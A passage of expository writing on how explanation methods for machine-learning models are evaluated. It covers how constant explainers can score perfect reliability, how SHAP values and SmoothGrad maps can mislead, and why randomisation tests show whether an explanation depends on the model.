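The explainer with three different scores gets a perfect result on all three metrics. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Sengupta and colleagues demonstrated it with a constant explainer, which had an ERI of 1.00 for changes over time. They also used R² to measure how useful the top-ranked features were for prediction. The constant explainer scored about 0, whereas a gradient-based method scored 0.87 despite an ERI of 0.21. They also list perfect reliability for a method called MCIR, but note that this follows from the method's construction rather than from an experiment.

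Sengupta and colleagues conclude that a useful explanation must be reliable, but that reliability alone is not enough. This requirement is too strict for rankings. If a model relies equally on the wheels and the body, an accurate method may put either one first in different runs. Conti and colleagues make the same point about low k-stability. When concepts are equally important, the right response is to report a tie.

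More realistic methods can also be stable and misleading. In one of the heart-disease examples from Günther and colleagues, the SHAP values for age were similar among patients of similar ages and rose with age. But increasing only the patient's age lowered the predicted risk, because age also changed the contributions of other features. A doctor looking at the SHAP values for age might wrongly conclude that the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older.

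Smoothing can create a similar problem. Bansal and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of an image. As they increased the number of copies, the maps for an ordinary classifier became up to 1.4 times as similar to those for a classifier trained to resist small changes in the input. The smoother maps could give a false impression of how the ordinary classifier worked.

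A sensitivity test therefore needs evidence that the explanation depends on the model. Boggust and colleagues list tests that randomise a model's weights and check whether the explanation changes. A constant explainer would fail these tests. The reference row in the CONE-SHAP design is another check. If the exact scores put the window first, an explainer that always put the road first would have no spread between runs but would get the top concept wrong every time.
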